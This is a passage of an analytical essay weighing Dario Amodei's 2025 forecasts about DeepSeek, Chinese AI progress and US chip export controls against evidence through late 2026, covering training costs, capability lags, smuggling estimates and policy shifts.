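# Dario Amodei's forecasts on China, DeepSeek and chip export controls

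## What did Amodei forecast about China, and what did he recommend?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models. In January 2025 he published two pieces on the contest between the US and China in AI: a newspaper op-ed and, three weeks later, an essay about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had just startled investors. He forecast that "powerful AI", his term for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, would most likely exist by 2027. He argued that whether China would have it too depended above all on US export controls, which forbid the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China or require a licence for it.

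Amodei writes about China as an AI researcher and doesn't claim to be an expert on the country. Before he left OpenAI at the end of 2020, he was its vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to his host at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025. He was among the first to document scaling laws, which describe how models improve smoothly and predictably on a wide range of cognitive tasks as developers train them with more compute (the processing power that AI chips supply). His views on chips follow from that finding. He also runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial interest in how people interpret DeepSeek's success.

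### Chips and the export rules up to January 2025

Training a large model takes a vast number of simple calculations, most of which can run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this far faster than ordinary processors, but a large model needs many of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the V3 model was trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, with eight chips in each machine, fast links within each machine and a network connecting the machines. Training speed therefore depends on how fast each chip calculates, how fast it reads its own memory and how fast the chips exchange data. US officials have had to decide which of these speeds to limit, and Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, has designed products to fit each set of limits.

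The Commerce Department announced the first broad rules on 7 October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They restricted both what China could buy and what it could make. Suppliers applying for licences to ship US equipment to Chinese-owned plants that produced advanced chips faced a presumption of denial. The rules covered AI chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for the speed of the links between chips. The link-speed threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both thresholds, so China could not legally import it.

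Nvidia responded with the H800, which uses the same architecture as the H100. To comply with the rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). DeepSeek's programmers worked around the slower links. During training, they avoided splitting individual calculations among several chips, which requires constant traffic over the links, and they overlapped the remaining traffic with computation so that chips were not left idle.

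On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap by dropping link speed as a criterion and adding performance density, meaning processing performance per unit of chip area (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its performance score reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. These thresholds covered the H800. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned an AI chip around a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day", as quoted by CSIS. The new rules also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but CSET pointed out that a Chinese firm could still rent remote access to restricted chips in a data centre abroad.

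Nvidia redesigned its chip again, producing the H20. It has fewer processing cores than the H100 but keeps very fast memory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and the rules set no limit on the memory speed of a finished chip. In December 2024 officials banned sales of such memory to China as a separate component, but chips with the memory already inside stayed legal. Fast memory helps most with inference, running a trained model to produce answers. The think tank IFP, which favours tighter controls, puts the H20 about 20% ahead of the banned H100 at inference, though it is poor for training. In January 2025, China could not legally import the H100 or the H800, but it could import the H20 unless the buyer meant to put it in a supercomputer. This leniency was partly deliberate, since one aim of the controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding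 the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, was to protect US firms' revenue by letting them go on selling less advanced chips to China.

### January 2025

Amodei and Pottinger (2025) addressed *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 January, to the incoming Trump administration. Pottinger had been Trump's deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021. They wrote that by 2027, AI from the leading labs would likely be "smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering" and able to finish tasks that take people months or years. They thought China would likely need "years if not decades" to catch up in chip quality and quantity, and that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades. Their main worry was that Chinese firms were evading export controls by using shell companies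 to set up data centres in countries that could still import US chips. In mid-January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule to counter this, sorting countries into three tiers with different access to US chips.

On 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT on the iPhone, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of roughly $600 billion in market value (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). DeepSeek had said it developed its model for under $6 million. If good AI needed so few chips, Nvidia might sell fewer of them, and there might be little point in denying them to China.

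Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek's releases made the controls more important than they had been a week earlier. But Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, published the same day, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity was pushing Chinese engineers to use limited compute more efficiently.

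### The argument of the essay

Amodei argued that when it becomes cheaper to train a model of a given ability, companies spend the savings on training a smarter one, so chips become more valuable as methods improve. He saw DeepSeek's low training cost as an expected result of an existing trend in which costs fall about fourfold a year. He attributed R1's success to a "crossover point", a short period when a new training method is so cheap to apply that several companies can match the leaders.

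Amodei expected powerful AI to require millions of chips, cost at least tens of billions of dollars, and most likely arrive in 2026-2027. He wrote that several US companies "will definitely have" the chips, but that China could not make comparable ones any time soon and would have to get them from outside. He also argued that China could not smuggle in that many. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips, which Amodei valued at around $1 billion. He thought a trade of that size could stay hidden, but one of $10 billion or $100 billion hardly could. (At the same price, a million chips would cost $20 billion.) China would therefore have to buy the chips legally, which Washington could prevent. For this reason, he called well-enforced export controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips" and the most important factor in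 whether the world becomes unipolar, with only the US and its allies having powerful AI, or bipolar, with China having it as well.

Amodei's argument relies heavily on the weakness of Chinese chips, but he discusses it only in a footnote. He said more a week later on the podcast ChinaTalk, where he granted that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years but called that "almost irrelevant", because the critical period would come in "2026, 2027, or at the latest, 2030". In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he estimated that Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, and conceded that the controls might even stimulate Chinese industry.

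China might also get powerful AI without importing chips, by stealing a finished model or renting chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping state spies away from the best models for two years would be "quite challenging". Renting worried him less for the time being, since the US can cut off access at once, though he wanted it stopped "at scale" eventually. If either route worked well enough, the world could become bipolar even if the import ban held.

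### Forecasts, conditions and advice

Amodei's advice can be judged separately from his dates, since either could be right without the other. In the essay he recommended banning the H20 and closing other loopholes fast. He and Pottinger had asked for more. They wanted data centres in countries that China might use to get around the controls to receive US chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exported AI hardware, and the largest and most critical data centres to stay in the US and its closest partners. Amodei did not want the bans to cover products such as gaming consoles. He wrote that the bans were meant to keep China from military dominance while leaving it the scientific and medical benefits of AI. This fits the entente strategy he had proposed in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies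 would gain a lead in AI and share the benefits.

Much of what he said about the two worlds is conditional. If China gets the chips, it could direct more talent and capital to military uses of AI and might take a commanding lead. If it does not, the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. At most one of these conditions will come true, and even then the forecast will be hard to score because he said only what "could" or "might" happen.

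The claim about the controls is also hard to test because it applies only to "well-enforced" ones. If China ends up with millions of US chips, a defender can blame poor enforcement, and if it doesn't, the defender can say the controls worked. In 2025 IFP listed a series of setbacks, including Huawei's purchase of over two million advanced chip dies through shell companies, and concluded that the rationale for the controls was sound but their administration was at fault. Amodei reasoned similarly about DeepSeek's reported stock of chips. Some seemed to be smuggled, some predated a ban and some were still legal. He took this mixture as a sign that the controls were "actually working and adapting", though it could also be a sign that the rules arrive too late.

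The qualifier about enforcement is reasonable, since a rule that nobody enforces has no effect. But its meaning must be fixed in advance, and it can be taken from Amodei's own recommendations, which are that the US ban the H20, close the shell-company route and track the hardware. If Washington did all three and China still got millions of chips, the claim would be false. Without those measures, the strict claim would remain untested, and people could only argue about what would have happened under a different policy. CyberScoop reported that Gregory Allen of CSIS asked a House committee in 2025 where China's industry might be if US policy had been different.

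"Millions of chips" also needs a precise definition. IFP estimated in 2025 that China already held roughly a million H20s. Counting every chip equally would put China close to Amodei's threshold almost immediately, unless the count were weighted by training performance.

### The claims that events can check

1. DeepSeek-V3 was an expected point on the cost-decline trend. This holds up if other companies, US ones included, soon trained equally good models as cheaply. It fails if V3 cost far less than a fourfold yearly fall predicts and rivals took years to match it.

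2. The crossover point would pass quickly. The evidence to look for is a growing capability lag, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best US ones, as spending on reasoning models rises. A lag that stays small through 2026 would count against him.

3. Powerful AI would most likely arrive in 2026-2027. The op-ed gives the standard: better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and able to complete work that takes people months or years. If 2027 ends without such a system, the forecast has missed, though "most likely" is weaker than a flat prediction. At the Council on Foreign Relations he was 70 or 80 percent confident of it within about two to four years.

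4. Building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. A lab that got there with a small fraction of this would refute him. A copy made by distillation, that is, by training on a stronger model's outputs, would be poorer evidence, because someone had to pay for the original.

5. Several US companies would have chips on that scale in 2026-2027. Company disclosures and outside estimates of data-centre capacity can settle this one.

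6. Chinese chips would not compete with US ones any time soon. Huawei's output, adjusted for performance, is the main measure. A leading model that a Chinese lab trained on Chinese chips at full scale would tell against the claim, and so would large Huawei exports.

7. Smuggling could not supply the millions. Amodei expected tens of thousands of chips to get through. Credible estimates of a million or more would prove him wrong.

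8. The controls would widen the gap in compute. He guessed in January 2025 that the major US companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and expected the gap to "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters. A steady ratio would count against this, and so would a gap with some other cause, such as a Chinese decision not to buy.

9. The US lead could not exceed about two years, as he told ChinaTalk. A capability lag of more than 24 months would refute it.

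10. Export controls would decide between a unipolar and a bipolar world. It would support him if the lag grew after Washington tightened the rules and shrank after it loosened them, and if Chinese executives went on naming chips as their main constraint, as DeepSeek's chief executive Liang Wenfeng did in July 2024, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. It would count against him if Chinese labs built powerful AI without the chips, or got the chips and still fell far behind.

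## Was DeepSeek on the expected cost trend, and did Chinese labs then fall behind?

Amodei's claim that DeepSeek-V3 was an ordinary step in a long fall in costs depends on a short calculation that includes two of his own guesses. V3 is on the trend if those guesses are right, but cheaper than the trend under other reasonable ones. His next forecast, that Chinese labs would soon fall behind as reasoning models became expensive to train, has done worse. On broad measures, the best Chinese models trailed by roughly three to eight months in 2026, no further behind than he had said DeepSeek was at the start of 2025.

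### Why cheaper training leads to smarter models

Amodei explains the economics of AI with three "dynamics". One is the scaling laws, which he helped to document. To illustrate them, he supposes that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less money, which shifts the whole curve. If a new idea doubles what a unit of compute achieves, the 40% model costs $5 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes one of 2x and very occasionally one of 10x. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms improved efficiency by about 1.68x a year. By January 2025 he guessed the rate was about 4x a year, partly because progress had sped up and partly because the older figure didn't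 count hardware improvements.

A company whose costs fall fourfold could train the 60% model for $25 million and keep the other $75 million. If it spends the full $100 million, it gets the model that would previously have cost $400 million, which would reach about 72% on the same curve. Amodei expects companies to choose the better model, because a tenfold increase in training may raise a model from an undergraduate's skill to a PhD's. His prediction depends on customers continuing to pay for extra ability.

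So far it has held. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4 in 2023 and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5 in 2025. DeepSeek also turned its savings into ability, on a smaller budget. Its updated R1 of May 2025 and its V3.2 of December 2025 each took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but V3.2 scored four points higher on Epoch's index of general capability. (Eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5.)

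The remaining dynamic is a change in what companies scale. Until 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns from internet text. In 2024 they began adding a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code, and learns from the attempts that succeed. Nobody had yet spent much on this stage, so raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. V3 is a pretrained model and R1 is V3 with the new stage added, so V3 is the test of the cost trend and R1 is the test of the crossover point.

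### What should V3 have cost?

DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compared it with, cost "a few $10M's". He declined to be more exact, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure. If "a few" means two to four, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 7.1 times as much as V3's final run.

Amodei dated Sonnet's training to 7-10 months before V3's. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 4^(7/12), or 2.2, in seven months and 4^(10/12), or 3.2, in ten. But he also judged V3 to be weaker by "~2x on the scaling curve", which means DeepSeek would have had to spend about twice as much to match Sonnet. The expected saving for V3 is therefore about twice what the time gap alone implies.

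| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Expected saving if V3 equals Sonnet | Expected saving if V3 is 2x weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68x (2020 estimate) | 1.4-1.5 times | 2.7-3.1 times |
| 4x (2025 guess) | 2.2-3.2 times | 4.5-6.3 times |

Only a fourfold annual fall in costs combined with a weaker V3 gives a range that overlaps with 3.6-7.1. If we use the middle of each range ($30 million for Sonnet and a gap of eight and a half months), V3's cost implies that costs were falling 4.0-fold a year if V3 was 2x weaker than Sonnet, and almost 11-fold if it was equally good. Whether V3 was on trend therefore depends as much on how its quality compared with Sonnet's as on the assumed rate of decline.

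Amodei expected a saving of about 8x. He assumed a full year of the fourfold annual fall in cost, although he had just given the gap as 7-10 months. V3 looks slightly expensive against 8x, and he concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", but his own dates support only "on-trend at best".

Outside evidence supports both ends of his seven-to-ten-month range. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks and scored V3 at 94.1, just under the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, a model nearly ten months older. But neither comparison can be used to put a dollar figure on V3's shortfall against Sonnet, and he called even his 2x estimate of that shortfall "quite generous" to DeepSeek.

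The fourfold guess is harder to test. The updated R1 took about a fifth of the compute that GPT-4 had taken 26 months earlier. If the two models were equally good, the compute needed would have fallen 2.1x a year. R1 is far better, so the true rate was higher, and counting operations leaves out savings from cheaper hardware. This makes 1.68x look too low for these years, although part of R1's gain came from reinforcement learning, which Amodei treats separately. Comparisons between single pairs of models vary too much to give a more precise rate. For example, the updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with an eighth of the compute, while a fourfold yearly trend implies a reduction of only 1.4x over three months. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, but that estimate covers running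 a finished model and excludes training.

A later US model is better evidence for Amodei's view than his arithmetic is. He predicted that US companies would "soon follow suit", and in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. By Epoch's estimates, it took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, slightly more than the version of R1 released ten weeks earlier, and scored about a point and a half lower. The margin of error on that score is wide, but if V3 had been a breakthrough that rivals needed years to match, a US company should not have come this close so soon.

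Much of the alarm in January 2025 came from confusing the $5.6 million price of one training run with DeepSeek's total spending. That figure leaves out experiments, failed runs and the research behind the method. DeepSeek's reported stock of chips would have cost $1 billion by Amodei's estimate, nearly 180 times as much as the run, which used about 4% of the chips. If the report was right, which Amodei said he couldn't be certain of, DeepSeek's total spending was, in his words, "not vastly different" from that of US labs.

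### Did the crossover point end quickly?

Amodei thought that R1 had probably cost very little to make once V3 existed. He expected the crossover point to end "rapidly" as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. If he was right, Chinese labs' capability lag should have been smallest around January 2025.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back from the day its developer published the weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its own index, and its *Open-weight models* lists a separate result for cybersecurity.

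The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) adapts a method from school testing to find the older US model whose ability matches that of the model being tested. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and estimates every θ and δ from the results. CAISI applied this method to DeepSeek's V4 Pro and again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are both Chinese developers of open-weight models.

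| Model | Lag behind the best US or closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7-10 months, by training date | Amodei |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Raschka |
| Leading open-weight models, as of October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Leading open-weight models, January-May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
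| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3, tested October 2026 | 6-7 months in cybersecurity | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December | Raschka |

The crossover was real. DeepSeek went from at least seven months behind with V3 to about four months behind with R1, in under a month. But on the general indexes the lag then stayed where it was. Raschka puts it at 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The K3.1 Pro figure had risen to 93 by 3 December only because the count continues until a better open model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. At that point, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1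 Pro* (2026).

These lags are for open-weight models, and a Chinese lab could keep a stronger model closed. That made little difference in the spring of 2026, when Epoch scored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max slightly below the open Kimi K2.6. Raschka also points out that labs may reach a score privately long before they release anything, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the release dates suggest.

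Chinese labs are further behind on tests that developers can't prepare for. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report and about eight months behind on CAISI's. It solved 97% of the problems in one maths competition set, more than Claude Opus 4.6, but on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4-6 months behind on public tests and 8-10 months behind on private ones. It also found that the gap had been smallest around the release of R1, which is the best support for Amodei's forecast.

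CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covers CAISI's 2025 tests of earlier DeepSeek models, quotes the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". This is a reason for some caution, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and its tests have consistently shown that Chinese labs come closest on short problems with a definite answer and are further behind when a model has to work through a long task by itself. In late 2025, for example, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking ahead of GPT-5 on one set of maths problems, but on a test of fixing real software Kimi solved 56% against 67% for Claude Opus 4, a model almost six months older.

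Hacking is a task of the second sort, and there the lag has been shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at 4-7 months for recent models, down from 6-10 through most of 2025. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on 70 narrow tasks and somewhat further behind on long ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best US models got to between 28 and 29. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately weakened that model's ability to write working exploits before release, so cyber results may become a poorer guide.

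Amodei's forecast failed as he worded it. Almost two years later, several Chinese companies make good reasoning models, and Moonshot says it put substantially more reinforcement learning into K3.1 Pro than into K3, so it has been moving up the same curve. The most favorable reading for him relies on the private tests, where the lag has returned to about what it was before R1 but hasn't grown beyond that.

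### Why did the lag stay small?

The forecast assumed that a follower would have to pay for reinforcement learning much as the leader had. Distillation weakens that assumption, because a company that trains its model on an existing model's answers avoids much of the cost of working out what good answers are. Amodei knew of reports of distillation in January 2025 but took no position on them. He accepted DeepSeek's account of its methods and attributed its success to "very talented engineers".

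By May 2026 his company was giving a fuller explanation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) still credits Chinese labs with world-class talent, but argues that they have stayed close only by also evading the chip controls, with smuggled or rented chips, and distilling US models on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all condemned this distillation, but they sell the models being distilled, so the Chinese testimony that Anthropic cites is harder to dismiss than their complaints. A former ByteDance researcher described distillation as a shortcut that spares labs from building their own data pipelines, and an article in a state-owned outlet called it a "back door" on which Chinese labs depend.

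Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder thought Kimi K3's weak hacking results lent this some support. US companies block many hacking requests, so a lab distilling their models would collect few good examples of hacking. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less for hacking, and the test results can't distinguish between these explanations.

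The case for Chinese skill starts with Amodei's own praise of V3. He singled out DeepSeek's management of the key-value cache, where a model stores its work on earlier text to avoid repeating it, and how far it pushed "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model runs for each word. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese engineer's rebuttal of Amodei, agrees with him that V3 was no miracle and that DeepSeek merely got there first. The engineer says V3 came from pushing known techniques to their limits, but disagrees with Amodei about whether export controls can decide the race.

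Later models seem to be similarly efficient with compute. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index, using perhaps an eleventh of the compute. But distillation would produce the same result, since the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count towards the student's total. So although these figures look like the best evidence of skill, we can't tell from them how much of it was borrowed. The two explanations also overlap, as Anthropic concedes that a lab needs a fair amount of its own compute to distil effectively.

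Whichever explanation matters more, outsiders had expected the US advantage in chips to produce a clearer lead. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by 4o4-ai, found it "surprising" that the best closed models were not further ahead, given how much more compute their makers had. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he suggests that closed labs may still extend their lead by training directly on feedback from their users. That would favour the companies with the most customers and revenue, and rivals could not copy it just by collecting a model's answers.

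## Did chip controls decide between a unipolar and a bipolar world?

By December 2026, chip controls had not decided between a unipolar and a bipolar world. The US had roughly nine times as much AI compute as China, but the best Chinese models were only months behind and nobody had built powerful AI. These two years were a poor test of Amodei's claim, because Washington changed its chip rules several times and Chinese companies kept finding ways around them.

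### US policy after the essay

The H20 ban Amodei wanted began in April 2025, when the Commerce Department started requiring a licence for the chip, but Washington reversed course three months later. Sales didn't resume, because the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). This counts against his claim that well-enforced US controls are "the only thing" that can keep millions of chips out of China, since Beijing was also keeping chips out for part of 2025.

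The Trump administration also announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, so Chinese companies could keep renting US chips in third countries.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the arithmetic power of the H20. A January 2026 rule put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 or AMD's comparable MI325X. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

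By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 of these chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures in November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to China's military.

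But the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Grunewald estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November, less than 5% of the number approved. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping them.

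The next change concerned rented chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, of smuggling chips, which it denies. The government later issued a rule on remote access. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

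According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, or linked group of data centres, that they know will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, unless they are US-owned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule was enough and older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* predicts that US policy will settle somewhere between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly.

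In these two years, Washington never banned the H20, closed the shell-company route and tracked exported hardware at the same time. Amodei's claim about "well-enforced" controls therefore remains untested if enforcement is judged by his own recommendations.

### How many chips does China have?

Chips differ so much in power that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip performs per second by the H100's figure. By the counts in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, China has legally imported nearly two million foreign AI chips since 2020. Three-quarters of them were H20s, however, and together they do the work of only about 460,000 H100s. (This understates the H20's value for inference.)

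ChinaTalk's estimates, which run to about the end of 2025, are as follows:

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000-570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000-1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000-1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000-1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8-4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need for training and use, and arrived at nearly the same total.

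Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on the dealers who resell them in China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, but allows for 10% to 80%.

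In the largest known case, US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. A company in Bangkok reportedly received the servers, which Epoch estimates contained about 80,000 chips. Grunewald notes that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

SemiAnalysis gives a much higher total in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), which says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The number of chips this represents depends on how much power each one needs, including its share of the server. The Supermicro case implies at least 1.25 kilowatts a chip (100 megawatts divided by 80,000), which gives up to 1.2 million chips. Nvidia's specification for an eight-chip B200 server, about 14.3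 kilowatts, implies 1.8 kilowatts a chip and a total of about 840,000. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives "up to 1.5 million", which allows only one kilowatt a chip.

The first two conversions both give roughly 2.1 million H100-equivalents, because the chips that need more power also do more work. That is over three times Epoch's median. SemiAnalysis's figure may be higher partly because it includes chips smuggled in 2026. Epoch's figure is easier to rely on, because only subscribers can inspect the database behind SemiAnalysis's. Amodei thought the controls might let through "a few tens of thousands" of chips, and even Epoch's lower bound is several times that.

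**Rented chips** are the hardest to count because cloud companies don't disclose their customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the low end is more likely. Tencent alone agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could train large models on such distant machines, but the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have done so in Southeast Asian data centres.

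Amodei had worried less about renting because the US could cut it off. Patel and colleagues argue for allowing it partly for the same reason, adding that US companies collect the profits and the US government can monitor what Chinese labs are doing. The November rule will show whether Washington can withdraw the access.

Amodei's forecast about Chinese-made chips has done well. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, explain that Huawei makes both weaker chips and fewer of them, which together leave it with about 4% of Nvidia's output. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that puts Huawei's production at 1-2% of the US total. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs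 on Huawei chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

### Can $10 billion of chips stay hidden?

Amodei doubted that chips could be smuggled into China on a large scale. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman infer from public trade statistics that at least $11 billion worth of AI servers reached China through irregular channels in 2026.

They compare customs records. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears as Taiwanese in China's figures and as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Some mismatch is normal, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost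 $350,000-450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Licensed H200s would also appear in the Chinese figures, so some of the $11 billion may be legal. An earlier and more cautious analysis, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024-25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

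If the $11 billion figure is even roughly right, Amodei was correct that trade on this scale is hard to hide, since analysts found it in published statistics. But he took this as a reason to expect that the trade wouldn't happen, and the authorities were slow to act on the public evidence. The amount is still well short of what he thought powerful AI would require. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Supermicro case, $11 billion buys about 350,000 chips, and a million would cost $31 billion.

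### How large is the gap in compute?

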